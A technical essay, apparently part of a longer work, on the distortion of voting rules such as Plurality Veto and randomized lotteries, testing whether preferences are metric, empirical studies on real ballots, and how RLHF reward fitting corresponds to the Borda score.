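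When a large group makes a single irreversible decision whose outcome can't be shared, and preferences may not be metric, the deterministic Pruned Plurality Veto is safer than the randomized Truncated Harmonic rule. With five alternatives and ε = 1, Pruned Plurality Veto's utilitarian bound of 175 is weak, but it applies to whichever alternative wins. The Truncated Harmonic rule's bound of 31 applies only to the average over its lottery. At least five times in six, that lottery picks the Plurality Veto winner, whose loss can grow with the number of voters. The lottery's better average is a good reason to use it when a group makes many separate decisions and no single bad outcome would be disastrous.

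## Can data show whether preferences are metric?

The thousand ballots from the first section are consistent with preferences based on distances, but also with preferences under which X is nearly worthless. Rankings can rule out particular kinds of metric, such as distances on a flat map, but ruling out every metric requires some information about how strong the preferences are.

### Every set of rankings fits some metric

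Any profile of rankings over five alternatives is consistent with some metric. One such metric puts each voter at distance 1 from their first choice, 1.25 from their second, then 1.5, 1.75 and 2, and sets the distance between any two voters, and between any two alternatives, to 1. No distance is greater than 2, and any two add up to at least 2, so the triangle inequality always holds. Each voter's distances also rank the alternatives as their ballot does, with no ties. The same construction works for more alternatives, with smaller steps.

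The metric assumption restricts how strongly voters can prefer one candidate to another, but not how they rank the candidates. So an election that collects only rankings can't provide evidence for or against the assumption, however many people vote.

### Rankings can rule out a line or a plane

Political scientists often make the much stronger assumption that voters and candidates are points in Euclidean space with one, two or three dimensions. Rankings can refute this. In an earlier example, four voters ranked A, B, C, three ranked B, C, A and two ranked C, A, B. If the voters and alternatives were on a line, nobody would rank the middle alternative last, because nobody is farther from it than from both of the others. But each alternative is last on some ballot, so these preferences can't be represented on a line.

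Bogomolnaia and Laslier (2004) show in *Euclidean preferences* that every profile of n voters and m alternatives fits in a space whose number of dimensions is the smaller of n and m − 1. For ten alternatives and a large electorate, nine dimensions are always enough, and some profiles need all nine. Thorburn, Polukarov and Ventre (2022) show in *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model* that if voters rank at random and there are few dimensions compared with the numbers of voters and alternatives, almost every profile contains a longer version of the cycle above and so doesn't fit in those dimensions.

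Real voters don't rank at random, so Escoffier, Spanjaard and Tydrichová (2023), in *Algorithmic Recognition of 2-Euclidean Preferences*, tested 7,741 files of complete rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. Their program first looks for proof that no plane can fit, such as too many different rankings of some subset of the alternatives. If it finds none, it places the alternatives at random in a plane and checks whether every ballot fits, repeating this for up to an hour. It proved that 91.5% of the files don't fit a plane and that about 4% do, and left the rest undecided.

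Most of the files that fit are too small to be informative. *2-Dimensional Euclidean Preferences* (Bulteau and Chen, 2022) shows that a plane can represent any profile with two voters, with three alternatives, or with three voters and up to seven alternatives. The table's fourth column excludes these cases. The last column gives the average share of voters that Escoffier and his co-authors could fit by keeping only the most common rankings.

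| Alternatives | Possible rankings | Rankings a plane allows, at most | Non-trivial profiles that fit exactly | Voters who fit, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 46 (38%) | 10 of 13 | 87% |
| 6 | 720 | 101 (14%) | 3 of 18 | 59% |
| 7 | 5,040 | 197 (4%) | 5 of 22 | 60% |
| 8 | 40,320 | 351 (0.9%) | 1 of 27 | 42% |

One careless ballot can rule out an exact fit, so the last column is more informative. If a very large electorate ranked eight alternatives at random, a plane would fit fewer than 1% of the voters, so 42% suggests that real rankings have a good deal of structure. Some of that 42% comes from profiles with few voters, which are easy to fit. Some of it may not reflect spatial structure, since voters who broadly agree on which candidates are good would also submit many similar rankings.

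Adding a second dimension can greatly increase the share of voters whose preferences fit a spatial model. Escoffier and colleagues cite an analysis of the 2002 Irish general election by Sui and co-authors, who used a looser condition than Euclidean distance, requiring only that a voter's preference fall steadily on either side of their favourite along an axis. The best single axis fit 2.9% of voters in Dublin West and 0.4% in Dublin North. Two axes fit 65.7% and 47.3%.

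Researchers also use programs that look for the best approximate map, but these can give a meaningless map a good score. They may put all the alternatives on a circle and all the voters near its centre, so that each voter is almost equally far from every alternative and no ballot is badly violated. Peters (2016) points out in *Recognising Multidimensional Euclidean Preferences* that if ties count as a fit, this arrangement represents every profile perfectly in two dimensions. A small fitting error is therefore weak evidence of metric preferences unless each voter's distances to the alternatives also differ clearly.

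### American voters on an ideological map

A different kind of test uses an existing map of political positions. Political scientists place members of the US Congress on a plane according to their votes, with one axis for economic conservatism and another for social issues. In *Euclidean Revealed Preferences*, Henry and Mourifié (2011) tested whether ordinary voters choose the nearest candidate on this map. They used the elections of 2000, 2004 and 2008, in which people voted for a president, a senator and a representative at the same time.

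With two candidates in each of three races, there are eight ways to vote. In each race, a line separates the positions closer to one candidate from those closer to the other. Three lines cut a plane into at most seven regions, so if everyone votes for the closer candidate, at least one combination of votes should never occur. Some voters cast such votes. Henry and Mourifié then relaxed the model by letting each voter weigh and combine the two axes in their own way. They still rejected the relaxed model at the 99% level in all three elections.

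This is strong evidence against that map but much weaker evidence against metric preferences in general, because the test also assumes that there are two dimensions, that voters see candidates where the map puts them, and that nothing else affects voters' preferences. Henry and Mourifié suggest that voters also care about charisma, experience and competence, which political scientists call valence.

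Valence doesn't violate the triangle inequality if all voters agree about it. Suppose each candidate's valence adds a fixed penalty to every voter's distance from that candidate. This is equivalent to moving the candidate to the end of a private road of that length, and distances along roads still form a metric. If some voters distrust a candidate whom others admire, the penalty differs between voters and the inequality can fail.

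Many of the other criticisms also concern the shape of the space. Thorburn and colleagues list several studies that support using city-block distance, which adds up the differences on each issue, instead of straight-line distance. *Real Preferences under Arbitrary Norms* (Zeitlin and Coupette, 2026) cites a growing body of work in which low-dimensional Euclidean space fits poorly even in politics. But city-block distance is also a metric, so the bounds on metric distortion cover it. Cai and colleagues defend the metric assumption on the grounds that the bounds hold for every metric that fits the ballots, so nobody needs to believe in a particular one. This answers the objection that political preferences don't fit a low-dimensional Euclidean space, but it doesn't address the concern that voters' costs may not be distances at all.

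### What ratings could test

Suppose voters give each alternative a numerical cost. If the costs are distances, then going from voter i to X directly is no longer than going via Y and another voter j:

$$d(i,X) \le d(i,Y) + d(j,Y) + d(j,X).$$

Moving d(i,Y) to the left shows that the gap between one voter's costs for X and Y can't exceed any other voter's combined cost for the two. This is because the gap is at most the distance between X and Y, and the combined cost is at least that distance.

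The condition is also sufficient. We can define the distance between any two points as the length of the shortest route between them, using only links between voters and alternatives, with each link's length equal to its cost. Under the condition, replacing three consecutive links with the direct link never makes a route longer. Repeating this step reduces any route between a voter and an alternative to the direct link, so the distance between them equals the original cost. A table of costs therefore comes from a metric exactly when it satisfies the condition for every pair of voters and every pair of alternatives. This test follows from the triangle inequality and is not an established statistical procedure.

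For example, suppose Ann and Ben both give Y five stars. Ben also gives X five stars, but Ann gives it one. If cost is the number of missing stars, Ann's costs for X and Y differ by 4 and Ben's add up to 0. The ratings fail the test because Ben's put X and Y at the same point, while Ann's put them four units apart.

Now suppose that a five-star option is still two units short of perfect. All four costs rise by 2, Ann's gap is still 4, and Ben's combined cost is now also 4, so the table passes. Adding a constant k to every cost leaves the gaps unchanged and raises every combined cost by 2k. Any table will therefore pass if k is half the largest amount by which a gap exceeds the combined cost. The test is meaningful only if zero cost has a definite meaning, as it does for travel time. A survey could try to define zero by asking how far each option falls short of the best the person can imagine,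 though people may not answer that consistently.

The same reasoning applies to utilities that sum to 1 for each voter, if cost is defined as 1 minus utility. One voter's costs for two alternatives then differ by at most 1, and another voter's costs for the two add up to at least 2 − 1 = 1. Such utilities therefore always pass the test and can be converted to distances. In the first story about the thousand ballots, X has a total cost of 999.2 and A has 750.2. X is only about a third worse than A by this measure, although A's welfare is 312 times as high.

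Whether preferences are metric therefore depends partly on what we count as zero. This also gives Plurality Veto a limited guarantee even for utilities. Its winner x has at most three times the cost of the best alternative o, so n − SW(x) ≤ 3(n − SW(o)), or

$$SW(x) \ge 3\,SW(o) - 2n.$$

The inequality guarantees that the winner is worth at least 0.7 to voters on average if the best alternative is worth 0.9, but it guarantees nothing if the best is worth 2/3 or less. On the thousand ballots, the best alternative is worth only about 0.25 on average, which is why Plurality Veto can do so badly there. The inequality has not been peer reviewed either, but it follows directly from the bound of 3.

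The test also needs a common unit, because it compares one person's costs with another's. If Ann tends to give more extreme numbers than Ben, their answers may fail the test for that reason alone. A researcher can look for a positive multiplier for each voter's costs that makes the whole table pass. The conditions are linear in the multipliers, so a computer can find suitable ones or prove that none exist. With 1,000 voters and five alternatives, there are about 20 million inequalities, and some will fail because of random errors, so the size of the failures matters more than whether there are any.

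### Ballots that mark strong preferences

Voters may find it easier to mark a few strong preferences than to rate every alternative. *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar et al., 2026) studies ballots on which voters rank the alternatives and can mark any step in the ranking as strong. A strong step from a to b means that the voter's distance to a is at most α times their distance to b, for a fixed α between 0 and 1.

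Such ballots can be inconsistent with every metric, except in the trivial case where all voters and alternatives are at one point. Let α be 1/3, and suppose two voters rank three alternatives in opposite orders, a, b, c and c, b, a. Both mark every step as strong, so each alternative is at most a third as far from the voter as the next one in the ranking. Let p be the first voter's distance to c and q the second voter's distance to a. The first voter is at most p/3 from b, so b and c are at least 2p/3 apart. The second voter is at most q/3 from b and q/9 from c, so b and c are at most 4q/9 apart. Hence p is at most 2q/3. By symmetry, q is at most 2p/3, so p and q must both be zero, which is the trivial case. The same argument works for any α below √2 − 1, or about 0.414.

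This derivation suggests a practical test. The test compares each voter's distances only with that same voter's other distances, so it needs no common unit, but "three times as far" still requires a meaningful zero. If many pairs of voters filled in ballots like these, and understood the marks as intended, we would have good evidence against a metric.

If preferences are metric, the marks can improve the guarantees, depending on whether marking is voluntary. When it is, the best possible distortion for deterministic rules is still 3, because voters might mark nothing. When voters have to mark every large enough step, a missing mark shows that the step is smaller than that. Abbaszadeh and colleagues give a rule that then guarantees a distortion much lower than 3 if every voter has a strong step near the top of their ranking. However, they prove that with α = 1/2 no deterministic rule can guarantee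 less than 2.2 for five alternatives or 2.88 for ten.

Suppose all voters mark the step from their first to their second choice as strong. In the proof for Plurality Veto, a voter's distance to their favourite is then at most α times their distance to any other alternative. This lowers the bound from 3 to 2 + α, or 2.5 for α = 1/2. Abbaszadeh and his co-authors expect most voters to have strong preferences near the top, because people tend to divide alternatives into a few they want and many they don't. That is plausible, but they offer no ballot data to support it.

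### Predicting choices from points in a space

Developers of AI systems also represent people's preferences as points in a space. They often use people's choices between pairs of responses to train a reward model, which scores each response. In *PAL*, Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) built reward models in which each user has an ideal point. This point is a weighted average of prototypes that all users share, so the model can estimate a new user's point from only a few comparisons. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) connects this method to the older use of ideal points in political science and psychology.

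In one version of PAL, a user is more likely to choose the response with the smaller squared distance from their ideal point. Another version uses the angle between two vectors, one for the response and one for what the user wants given the prompt. Chen and her co-authors found that PAL helped most clearly on data where they had built in the disagreement themselves. When they added colour filters to pairs of images and simulated users with different tastes in filters, PAL predicted 95.2% of choices, compared with 75.4% for a model with one shared preference.

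On real comparisons of text summaries, extra prototypes barely changed accuracy, which was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. Chen and colleagues attribute this to how such data are collected. Annotators get strict instructions and stay on the project only if they agree with the researchers, so the result doesn't show that people agree about summaries. In Pick-a-Pic, a set of image comparisons, different users agreed on 94.4% of the 12,487 training pairs labelled by more than one user.

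Even excellent predictions would not show that people's costs are distances. PAL predicts a choice from the difference between two scores, so adding a constant to all of a user's costs changes no prediction. Adding a large enough constant also makes any table of costs pass the test for a metric. We can therefore restate the scores of any reward model as distances without changing its accuracy, even if the model has no ideal points. A spatial model that predicts well is useful because it shows that a few coordinates summarize people's choices, but we can't use it to find the ratio of one response's cost to another's.

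The word "distance" is also used loosely in this field. A footnote in the PAL paper describes the reward as a proxy, not a real distance. A later version of PAL, in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025), scores a response by its inner product with the user's "ideal point". Unless the vectors have a fixed length, a response can always score higher by moving further in the same direction, so the ideal point is no longer the point the user most prefers.

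### Costs that are almost distances

The first version of PAL uses squared distance, which isn't a metric. If three points are at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance from the first to the last is 4, but the two steps between them add up to only 2. Gkatzelis and colleagues mention costs that grow non-linearly with distance as one reason the triangle inequality may fail. Such costs break the inequality only when they grow faster and faster with distance. If each extra mile adds less cost than the one before, and zero distance has zero cost, the costs still form a metric.

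A mild failure need not ruin the guarantee. Suppose the test on ratings holds after we multiply its right-hand side by some factor ρ, so that

$$c(i,X) \le \rho\,\big(c(i,Y) + c(j,Y) + c(j,X)\big)$$

for all voters and alternatives, where c is the cost. The proof for Plurality Veto uses the triangle inequality only in this form, so its bound becomes 3ρ. For squared distances ρ is 3, because the square of a sum of three numbers is at most three times the sum of their squares. Plurality Veto therefore loses at most a factor of 9. The even split between two alternatives now gives a ratio of 62.5 to 12.5, so no deterministic rule can guarantee less than 5.

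A single extreme answer can make ρ very large, or infinite if the three costs on the right are zero, as in the case of Ann and Ben. It may be better to measure the excess, the amount by which each inequality fails. The proof pairs each voter with one partner, so the winner's total cost is at most three times the optimum plus the excess from each of these pairs. One voter with extreme ratings appears in at most two pairs and so adds at most twice the largest excess, however many voters there are. Neither this bound nor the bound of 3ρ has been peer reviewed. This bound means that ratings can be useful even when they fail the test, provided their zero point is meaningful, because the size of the failures shows how much of the metric guarantee remains.

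## How voting rules fare on real ballots

A guarantee such as Plurality Veto's factor of 3 covers every possible set of ballots. Once the votes are in, we can calculate the largest possible loss on those ballots alone, which is often smaller. On the thousand ballots from the first section, Plurality Veto elects X, which 751 voters prefer to each rival. The majority bound therefore limits X's total distance to 2/0.751 − 1, or 1.66, times the optimum. X reaches this bound exactly if the five alternatives are at the tips of a star with arms half a unit long, A's supporters are at A, and everybody else is at the centre. The total distance is then 375.5 to A and 624.5 to X.

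Few profiles have such a simple answer, so researchers use linear programs, which maximize or minimize a weighted sum of unknown numbers subject to linear constraints.

### The worst metric for one profile

Ashish Goel, Anilesh Krishnaswamy and Kamesh Munagala described such a program in *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* (2016). The unknowns are the distances between all voters and alternatives. These distances must satisfy the triangle inequality and agree with the ballots, and one alternative o, assumed to be optimal, must have a total distance of 1 from the voters. The program maximizes the winner's total distance. Repeating this for every o and taking the largest result gives the winner's metric distortion on the profile.

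The triangle inequality makes the program slow. With 201 voters and 15 alternatives, it alone contributes about five million constraints. Frank and Lederer found a much smaller program, which also works for lotteries. It keeps only each voter's distances to the alternatives and one number t(x) for each alternative x, which stands for the distance between x and o. For a lottery p, the program maximizes the expected total distance, again with SC(o) = 1. The main constraints are

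$$t(x) - t(y) \le 2\,d(i,o), \qquad d(i,x) \le d(i,o) + t(y), \qquad t(x) \le d(i,x) + d(i,o),$$

where the first two apply whenever voter i ranks x above y, or x and y are the same.

Every consistent metric satisfies these constraints. The second holds because voter i is no farther from x than from y, and the distance from i to y is at most the distance from i to o plus the distance from o to y. Frank and Lederer prove the converse, that any solution of the small program yields a consistent metric with at least as large a loss. The number of constraints grows like nm² and is about 51,000 for 201 voters and 15 alternatives. They computed a lottery's distortion on a profile of that size in about 20 seconds on one processor core.

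### The worst utilities for one profile

For arbitrary utilities, *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, by Ebadian and colleagues, gives an even faster method. It uses their result that, in the worst case, each voter divides their point equally among their top r alternatives, for some r. Let $P_i(r)$ be the probability that the lottery elects one of voter i's top r. The lottery's utilitarian distortion is at most d if and only if every alternative a satisfies

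$$\sum_i \max_r \frac{\mathbb{1}[i \text{ ranks } a \text{ in the top } r] - d\,P_i(r)}{r} \le 0.$$

Each term is the voter's utility for *a*, minus *d* times their expected utility from the lottery. The worst *r* can differ between voters, but we can find it for each voter separately.

Applying this test to the thousand ballots shows that a single story can mislead. The first story, in which nearly everyone cares only about their favourite, is the worst case for the Truncated Harmonic rule but not for random dictatorship. If the 996 voters who rank X second split their point equally between their top two, X has a welfare of 502, while random dictatorship has an expected welfare of only 126.

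| Rule | Loss in the first story | Utilitarian distortion on the thousand ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality Veto | 312 | 312 |
| Truncated Harmonic, ε = 1 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| Pruned Plurality Veto, ε = 1 | 1 | 8.6 to 9.4 |
| Random dictatorship | 1.00 | 3.98 |
| Harmonic | 1.26 | 2.46 |

The range for Pruned Plurality Veto depends on the places that the profile leaves open. Ebadian and colleagues calculate that random dictatorship's worst-case distortion with five alternatives is 4.000, so these ballots are almost the worst possible for it. The general bound of m^1.5, which is about 11 for five alternatives, greatly overstates random dictatorship's distortion when there are few alternatives.

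A linear program can also find the lottery with the lowest utilitarian distortion on a profile. Boutilier and his co-authors gave the first one, whose size grows like nm². Ebadian and colleagues reduced this to nm. With 1,000 simulated voters and 60 alternatives, their program finished in under 150 seconds, while the older one finished within three hours under only one sampling model. They also ran both programs on 7,742 PrefLib profiles, with up to 14,081 voters and 1,080 alternatives. That experiment compared running times, so it doesn't show how much utility voting rules lose on real ballots.

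### Simulated elections and music charts

Frank and Lederer ran the largest of these experiments on metric distortion. They tested five randomized rules:

- random dictatorship
- maximal lotteries
- a version of maximal lotteries that uses only who wins each pairwise vote, ignoring the margins
- randomized Plurality Veto, which draws uniformly from the alternatives that could win under some order of the voters
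- the mixture by Charikar, Ramakrishnan, Wang and Wu, with its guarantee of 2.753

The third rule has a metric distortion of 4, the best possible for lotteries that use only pairwise winners. If a chain of k majority wins leads from x to y, the social cost of x is at most 1 + 2k times that of y. Every alternative this lottery can draw is at most two wins away from any given alternative, and the one drawn is at most one win away with probability at least 1/2. The average k is therefore at most 1.5, which gives the bound of 4.

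Frank and Lederer used 14 ways of generating ballots. One makes all rankings equally likely. Seven place voters and alternatives at random in a cube or ball with 1 to 15 dimensions. Three start from a common ranking and add varying amounts of noise (the Mallows model), and three use an urn model, in which each ranking drawn becomes more likely to be drawn again. They generated 1,000 profiles for each combination of method, number of alternatives (5, 10 or 15) and electorate size (20 sizes from 11 to 201), for a total of 840,000.

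| Rule | Guarantee | Average metric distortion in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 3 | near 2 for large, uniformly random electorates; clearly worse than the others when preferences have structure |
| Maximal lotteries | 3 | about 2.25 for five alternatives and uniformly random rankings; close to the mixture when preferences have structure |
| Maximal lotteries, pairwise winners only | 4 | almost the same as ordinary maximal lotteries |
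| Randomized Plurality Veto | 3 | mostly below 2 for five alternatives in a three-dimensional cube, above 2.2 for 15 |
| Mixture by Charikar and co-authors | 2.753 | 2 to 2.15 in nearly all settings |

Most averages lie between 2 and 2.5, so the rules differ much less on average than in their guarantees. The two kinds of maximal lottery perform almost identically, although one has a guarantee of 3 and the other a guarantee of 4. Random dictatorship performs worse because it uses only voters' first choices, which leaves out good compromises.

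The real data in the study are Spotify charts from 2017. Each country is a voter that ranks songs by how often people there played them, and each day is an election. The study keeps only songs that all the included countries ranked, so a typical election has 40 to 50 voters and around 20 songs. Randomized Plurality Veto and the mixture usually did slightly better than maximal lotteries, and random dictatorship often did much worse. When one song dominated the charts, as often happened in the first three months, every rule except random dictatorship had very low distortion. Frank and Lederer suggest that their simulations, which rarely produce such a favourite, may still be too pessimistic.

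The evidence from music charts is good for comparing rules on metric distortion, but the charts are an unusual kind of election. The voters are countries, which have no single level of satisfaction, and nobody has to accept the winning song.

### When every ranking is equally likely

Frank and Lederer also proved that when many voters rank m alternatives uniformly at random, any rule with finite metric distortion has an average distortion that ends up between 2 and 2 + 1/(m − 1) as the number of voters grows. Deterministic rules reach the upper bound, and random dictatorship reaches the lower. With 15 alternatives, the bounds are 2 and 2.07, so the choice among these rules hardly affects the average distortion.

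To see where the numbers come from, suppose there are five alternatives, each one unit from the others, and all 120 rankings are equally common. Call one alternative o. The fifth of voters who rank o first are located at o. Everyone else is half a unit from o and from the alternatives they prefer to o, and 1.5 units from the rest. The average distance to o is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. For any other alternative a, half the voters are 0.5 away, a fifth are 1 away and the remaining three tenths are 1.5 away, so the average distance is 0.9, or 2.25 times the average for o. A uniform draw elects o a fifth of the time, so its average distance is 0.8, twice the optimum.

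The theorem applies to both rules that have guarantees in the metric and utilitarian cases. With five alternatives, Pruned Plurality Veto approaches 2.25. Frank and Lederer's formula for these ballots gives about 2.22 for the Truncated Harmonic rule with ε = 1, because that rule still selects the least likely alternative with a 2.3% chance.

With arbitrary utilities, the choice of rule matters far more on the same ballots. If a deterministic rule elects w, the voters who rank w first may be indifferent between all alternatives. Those who prefer a to w may divide their one point of utility equally among their top choices down to a, and all others may care only about their favourite. The total utility of a is then 9.0 times that of w with five alternatives, and 424 times with 100. Choosing the winner uniformly at random loses at most a factor of $H_m = 1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1m$, because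 its expected welfare is always n/m and no alternative can have more than $nH_m/m$ on these ballots.

| All rankings equally common | Metric, m = 5 | Metric, m = 100 | Utilitarian, m = 5 | Utilitarian, m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any single winner | 2.25 | 2.01 | 9.0 | 424 |
| Uniform draw | 2 | 2 | 2.28 | 5.19 |

The figures in the utilitarian columns are calculated directly with the test above and have not been peer reviewed. For 100 alternatives, the distortion of 424 is far below 4,901, the lowest that any deterministic rule can achieve on the worst ballots. For five alternatives, however, the distortion of 9.0 is close to the 11.4 of the best deterministic scoring rule that Ebadian and colleagues found.

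### Eurovision and Formula One

*Metric-Distortion Bounds under Limited Information* (Anagnostides et al.) compares the winners of the Eurovision Song Contest finals from 2004 to 2008 with the songs that minimize metric distortion on the same ballots. In each final, 36 to 43 countries awarded points to their ten favourites among 24 or 25 songs. The winner had the lowest distortion in all five years, between 1.18 and 1.41. When voters rank only ten of 24 alternatives, no deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below 3.8.

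The values are low partly because the calculation assumes that each country with a song in the final is at distance zero from its favourite, presumably its own entry. This assumption excludes some metrics, so it can only lower the computed distortion. Ranking by points and ranking by distortion also differed more in the lower places than in the winners. In 2005, Greece came first in both rankings, but Malta and Romania followed on points, and Switzerland and Moldova on distortion. Switzerland and Moldova were within 0.013 of Greece, so distortion barely separated the top three.

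For Formula One, the study treats each race as a voter that ranks the drivers in finishing order. Lewis Hamilton won the championship every year from 2017 to 2020 and had the lowest distortion each time, between 1.67 and 2.2. In 2016, Nico Rosberg won by 385 points to 380, but Hamilton had the lower distortion, 2.83 compared with 3 for Rosberg.

The agreement in nine out of ten contests shows that minimizing distortion usually picks a sensible winner. It provides little evidence about whether the official scoring systems avoid large losses, because a dominant song or driver would win under most rules. In Formula One, the distances also do not measure anyone's dissatisfaction.

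Anagnostides and his co-authors also simulated incomplete ballots, with 50 voters ranking four to ten alternatives uniformly at random. Metric distortion fell as voters ranked more alternatives, but ranking the bottom half of the ballot brought no real improvement.

In real elections, many people don't vote at all. If a rule has metric distortion ℓ among those who vote and a share s of the population stays away, the distortion for everybody is at most

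$$\ell + \frac{s}{1-s}(\ell+1).$$

For ℓ = 3, the bound on distortion is 4 when a fifth of voters stay away and 7 when half do. It holds whoever is missing, even if they all dislike the winner. Random sampling gives a much stronger guarantee. Anagnostides and his co-authors show that sampling a number of voters proportional to m/δ² achieves a distortion of 3 + δ with 99% probability, however large the population.

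### What the experiments imply for the two-case rules

Neither Frank and Lederer nor Anagnostides and colleagues tested Pruned Plurality Veto or the Truncated Harmonic rule. But some of their results carry over.

With ε = 1, pruning has no effect when there are at most seven times as many voters as alternatives. The Spotify elections, with at most about 50 voters and around 20 songs, are well within this limit, so Pruned Plurality Veto would elect the same song as ordinary Plurality Veto with the same order of voters. Frank and Lederer drew at random from all the possible winners, and the distortion of such a draw is no higher than the average distortion of those winners. Their good result for Plurality Veto is therefore encouraging for the pruned rule, but somewhat overstates how well it would do.

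The proof of the Truncated Harmonic rule's metric guarantee shows that, on each profile, the rule's distortion is at most 1 + ε/3 times that of the Plurality Veto winner it starts from. For example, if that winner has a distortion of 2.2 on some profile, the rule with ε = 1 has a distortion of at most about 2.93.

These inferences concern only metric distortion. Learning how well the rules perform when preferences are not metric would require running them on ballots with many voters per alternative, where pruning matters, and calculating the utilitarian distortion as well.

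### Worst cases and typical elections

*Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* remarks that lower bounds on distortion often come from pathological cases. If so, choosing a rule by its worst-case guarantee may mean choosing it for its behaviour in elections that never happen. Frank and Lederer's average-case results support this objection in the metric case. They conclude that maximal lotteries, which have other attractive properties, are often nearly as good as rules designed for low distortion.

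However, in their urn simulations, every rule came close to its worst case on some profile. The urn can produce a few large blocs of identical ballots, and Frank and Lederer point to the case where the blocs have different favourites but share a second choice. The thousand ballots have this form, and so might the ballots of a country with a few disciplined parties and one widely acceptable compromise candidate. For arbitrary utilities, the objection is weaker still when there are few alternatives, since even uniformly random ballots allow a ninefold loss from choosing a single winner.

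These experiments average over ballots but assume the worst possible intensities for each set of ballots, so their averages are pessimistic. A group may lose nothing even when the computed distortion is 2.25. On uniformly random ballots, for example, if every voter attached the same utilities to first place, second place and so on, all alternatives would have equal welfare and any winner would be optimal.

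Frank and Lederer's simulations on a line show how far computed distortion can exceed the true loss. Maximal lotteries always elect the Condorcet winner in these simulations, and its computed distortion sometimes comes close to 3 when it only narrowly beats a neighbour. But if many voters are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average distance to an alternative at position x is (1 + x²)/2. The alternative nearest the middle is therefore both the best one and the Condorcet winner, so the true loss is zero.

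Measuring actual losses requires ratings or distances as well as rankings. Frank and Lederer generated the true distances in their spatial simulations, but the averages they report are worst cases over all metrics that fit the rankings. The Eurovision and Formula One figures are also worst cases. A worst case is an upper bound on the actual loss, so even a high figure doesn't establish that any loss occurred.

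### Choosing the winner profile by profile

A group can calculate the metric distortion of every alternative on its actual ballots and elect the one with the lowest. Goel, Krishnaswamy and Munagala conjectured that this method's distortion never exceeds 3, and a later proof that some alternative always has a distortion of at most 3 confirmed it. Anagnostides and colleagues show that, on some profiles, this method elects an alternative with a distortion close to 1, while the 2020 rule by Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah, which is optimal only in the worst case, has a distortion of almost 3.

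The same idea gives a rule that combines the metric and utilitarian guarantees. It elects the alternative with the lowest utilitarian distortion among those whose metric distortion on the ballots is at most 3 + ε/3. The Pruned Plurality Veto winner is always among these alternatives, by the direct argument given earlier. The new rule therefore has both of that rule's guarantees, and its utilitarian distortion is never higher than Pruned Plurality Veto's on any profile. This combination has not been peer reviewed, but anyone who prefers the published metric bound can use 9 + ε as the limit instead.

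In the variant of the thousand ballots where 32 voters rank X first and 242 rank each of the others first, Pruned Plurality Veto with ε = 1 elects X, whose utilitarian distortion can reach 39. If we delete X and run Plurality Veto, the winner has a metric distortion of at most 3.07 on the full ballots, within the limit of 3.33. Its utilitarian distortion is below 10, so the combined rule would not elect X.

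The approach also works for lotteries, since mixing two lotteries that meet a distortion limit produces another that meets it. Its main disadvantage is that voters can't check the count by hand, which they can do with Plurality Veto. Ebadian and colleagues expect that some organizations will prefer a familiar rule, for its other properties or because they already use it. They can still use the programs to calculate how much worse their rule's choice might be than the best alternative.

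## What can be proved about learning from human comparisons

Voting rules usually start from complete rankings. Developers who train language models on human feedback have less information, mostly single comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, made by people who often disagree. In voting terms, each response is an alternative, and the trained model acts as a lottery because it gives each possible response with some probability. Any method that turns comparisons into a model is therefore a kind of voting rule, and we can study its distortion.

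### RLHF in four steps

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe it, developers do the following:

1. They start with a language model that already produces usable text, and collect pairs of responses to each prompt.
2. They ask people which response in each pair they prefer.
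3. They fit a reward r(y) to each response y, as if all the choices came from one Bradley–Terry model. In this model a person chooses y over z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function. The fitted rewards are those that make the observed choices most likely.
4. They train the model to give responses with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

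The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the responses of the trained model π, where π₀ is the starting model. If the penalty has weight λ and training works perfectly, the trained model gives y with probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, does not learn a separate reward but in theory produces the same model, so the results below apply to it too.

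Step 3 treats disagreement as noise around a single shared opinion. When people really disagree, the fit can only be some compromise between their opinions.

### Why the fitted reward follows the Borda score

Fix one prompt, and suppose there are unlimited comparisons and every response can have its own reward. Each comparison pairs two responses drawn independently from a distribution μ, and P(y ≻ z) is the probability that a random person prefers y to z. At the best fit, a small change in r(y) cannot make the data more likely. Setting the derivative to zero gives

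$$\sum_z \mu(z)\,\sigma(r(y)-r(z)) = \sum_z \mu(z)\,P(y \succ z).$$

The right-hand side is the Borda score of y, the chance that a random person prefers y to a randomly drawn response. The left-hand side is f(r(y)), where $f(t) = \sum_z \mu(z)\,\sigma(t - r(z))$ increases with t. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the identity to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

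For example, suppose 60% of people rank three responses a, b, c and 40% rank them b, c, a. Response a beats each of the others 60% to 40%, and everyone prefers b to c. If all three appear equally often in the data, the Borda scores are 57% for a, 63% for b and 30% for c. The fitted rewards are 0 for a, 0.31 for b and −1.24 for c. According to this fit, people prefer b to a 58% of the time, but they prefer a to b 60% of the time.

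Training can turn this small gap in rewards into a large difference in behaviour. If the starting model gives the three responses equally often and λ is 0.1, the trained model gives b about 95% of the time.

Even if nobody's preferences change, the outcome also depends on which comparisons the developers collect. Response b wins only because it always beats c, while a beats c 60% of the time. If c makes up less than a fifth of the responses drawn for comparison, a has the higher Borda score.

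Some developers show each pair to several people and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that fitting rewards to these labels gives the Copeland rule, which ranks alternative *a* first in the example.

### NLHF and maximal lotteries

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) does without a reward. It looks for a model whose responses people prefer at least half the time, whichever other allowed model they are compared with. Formally, it solves

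$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} \sum_{y,z} \pi(y)\,\pi'(z)\,P(y \succ z).$$

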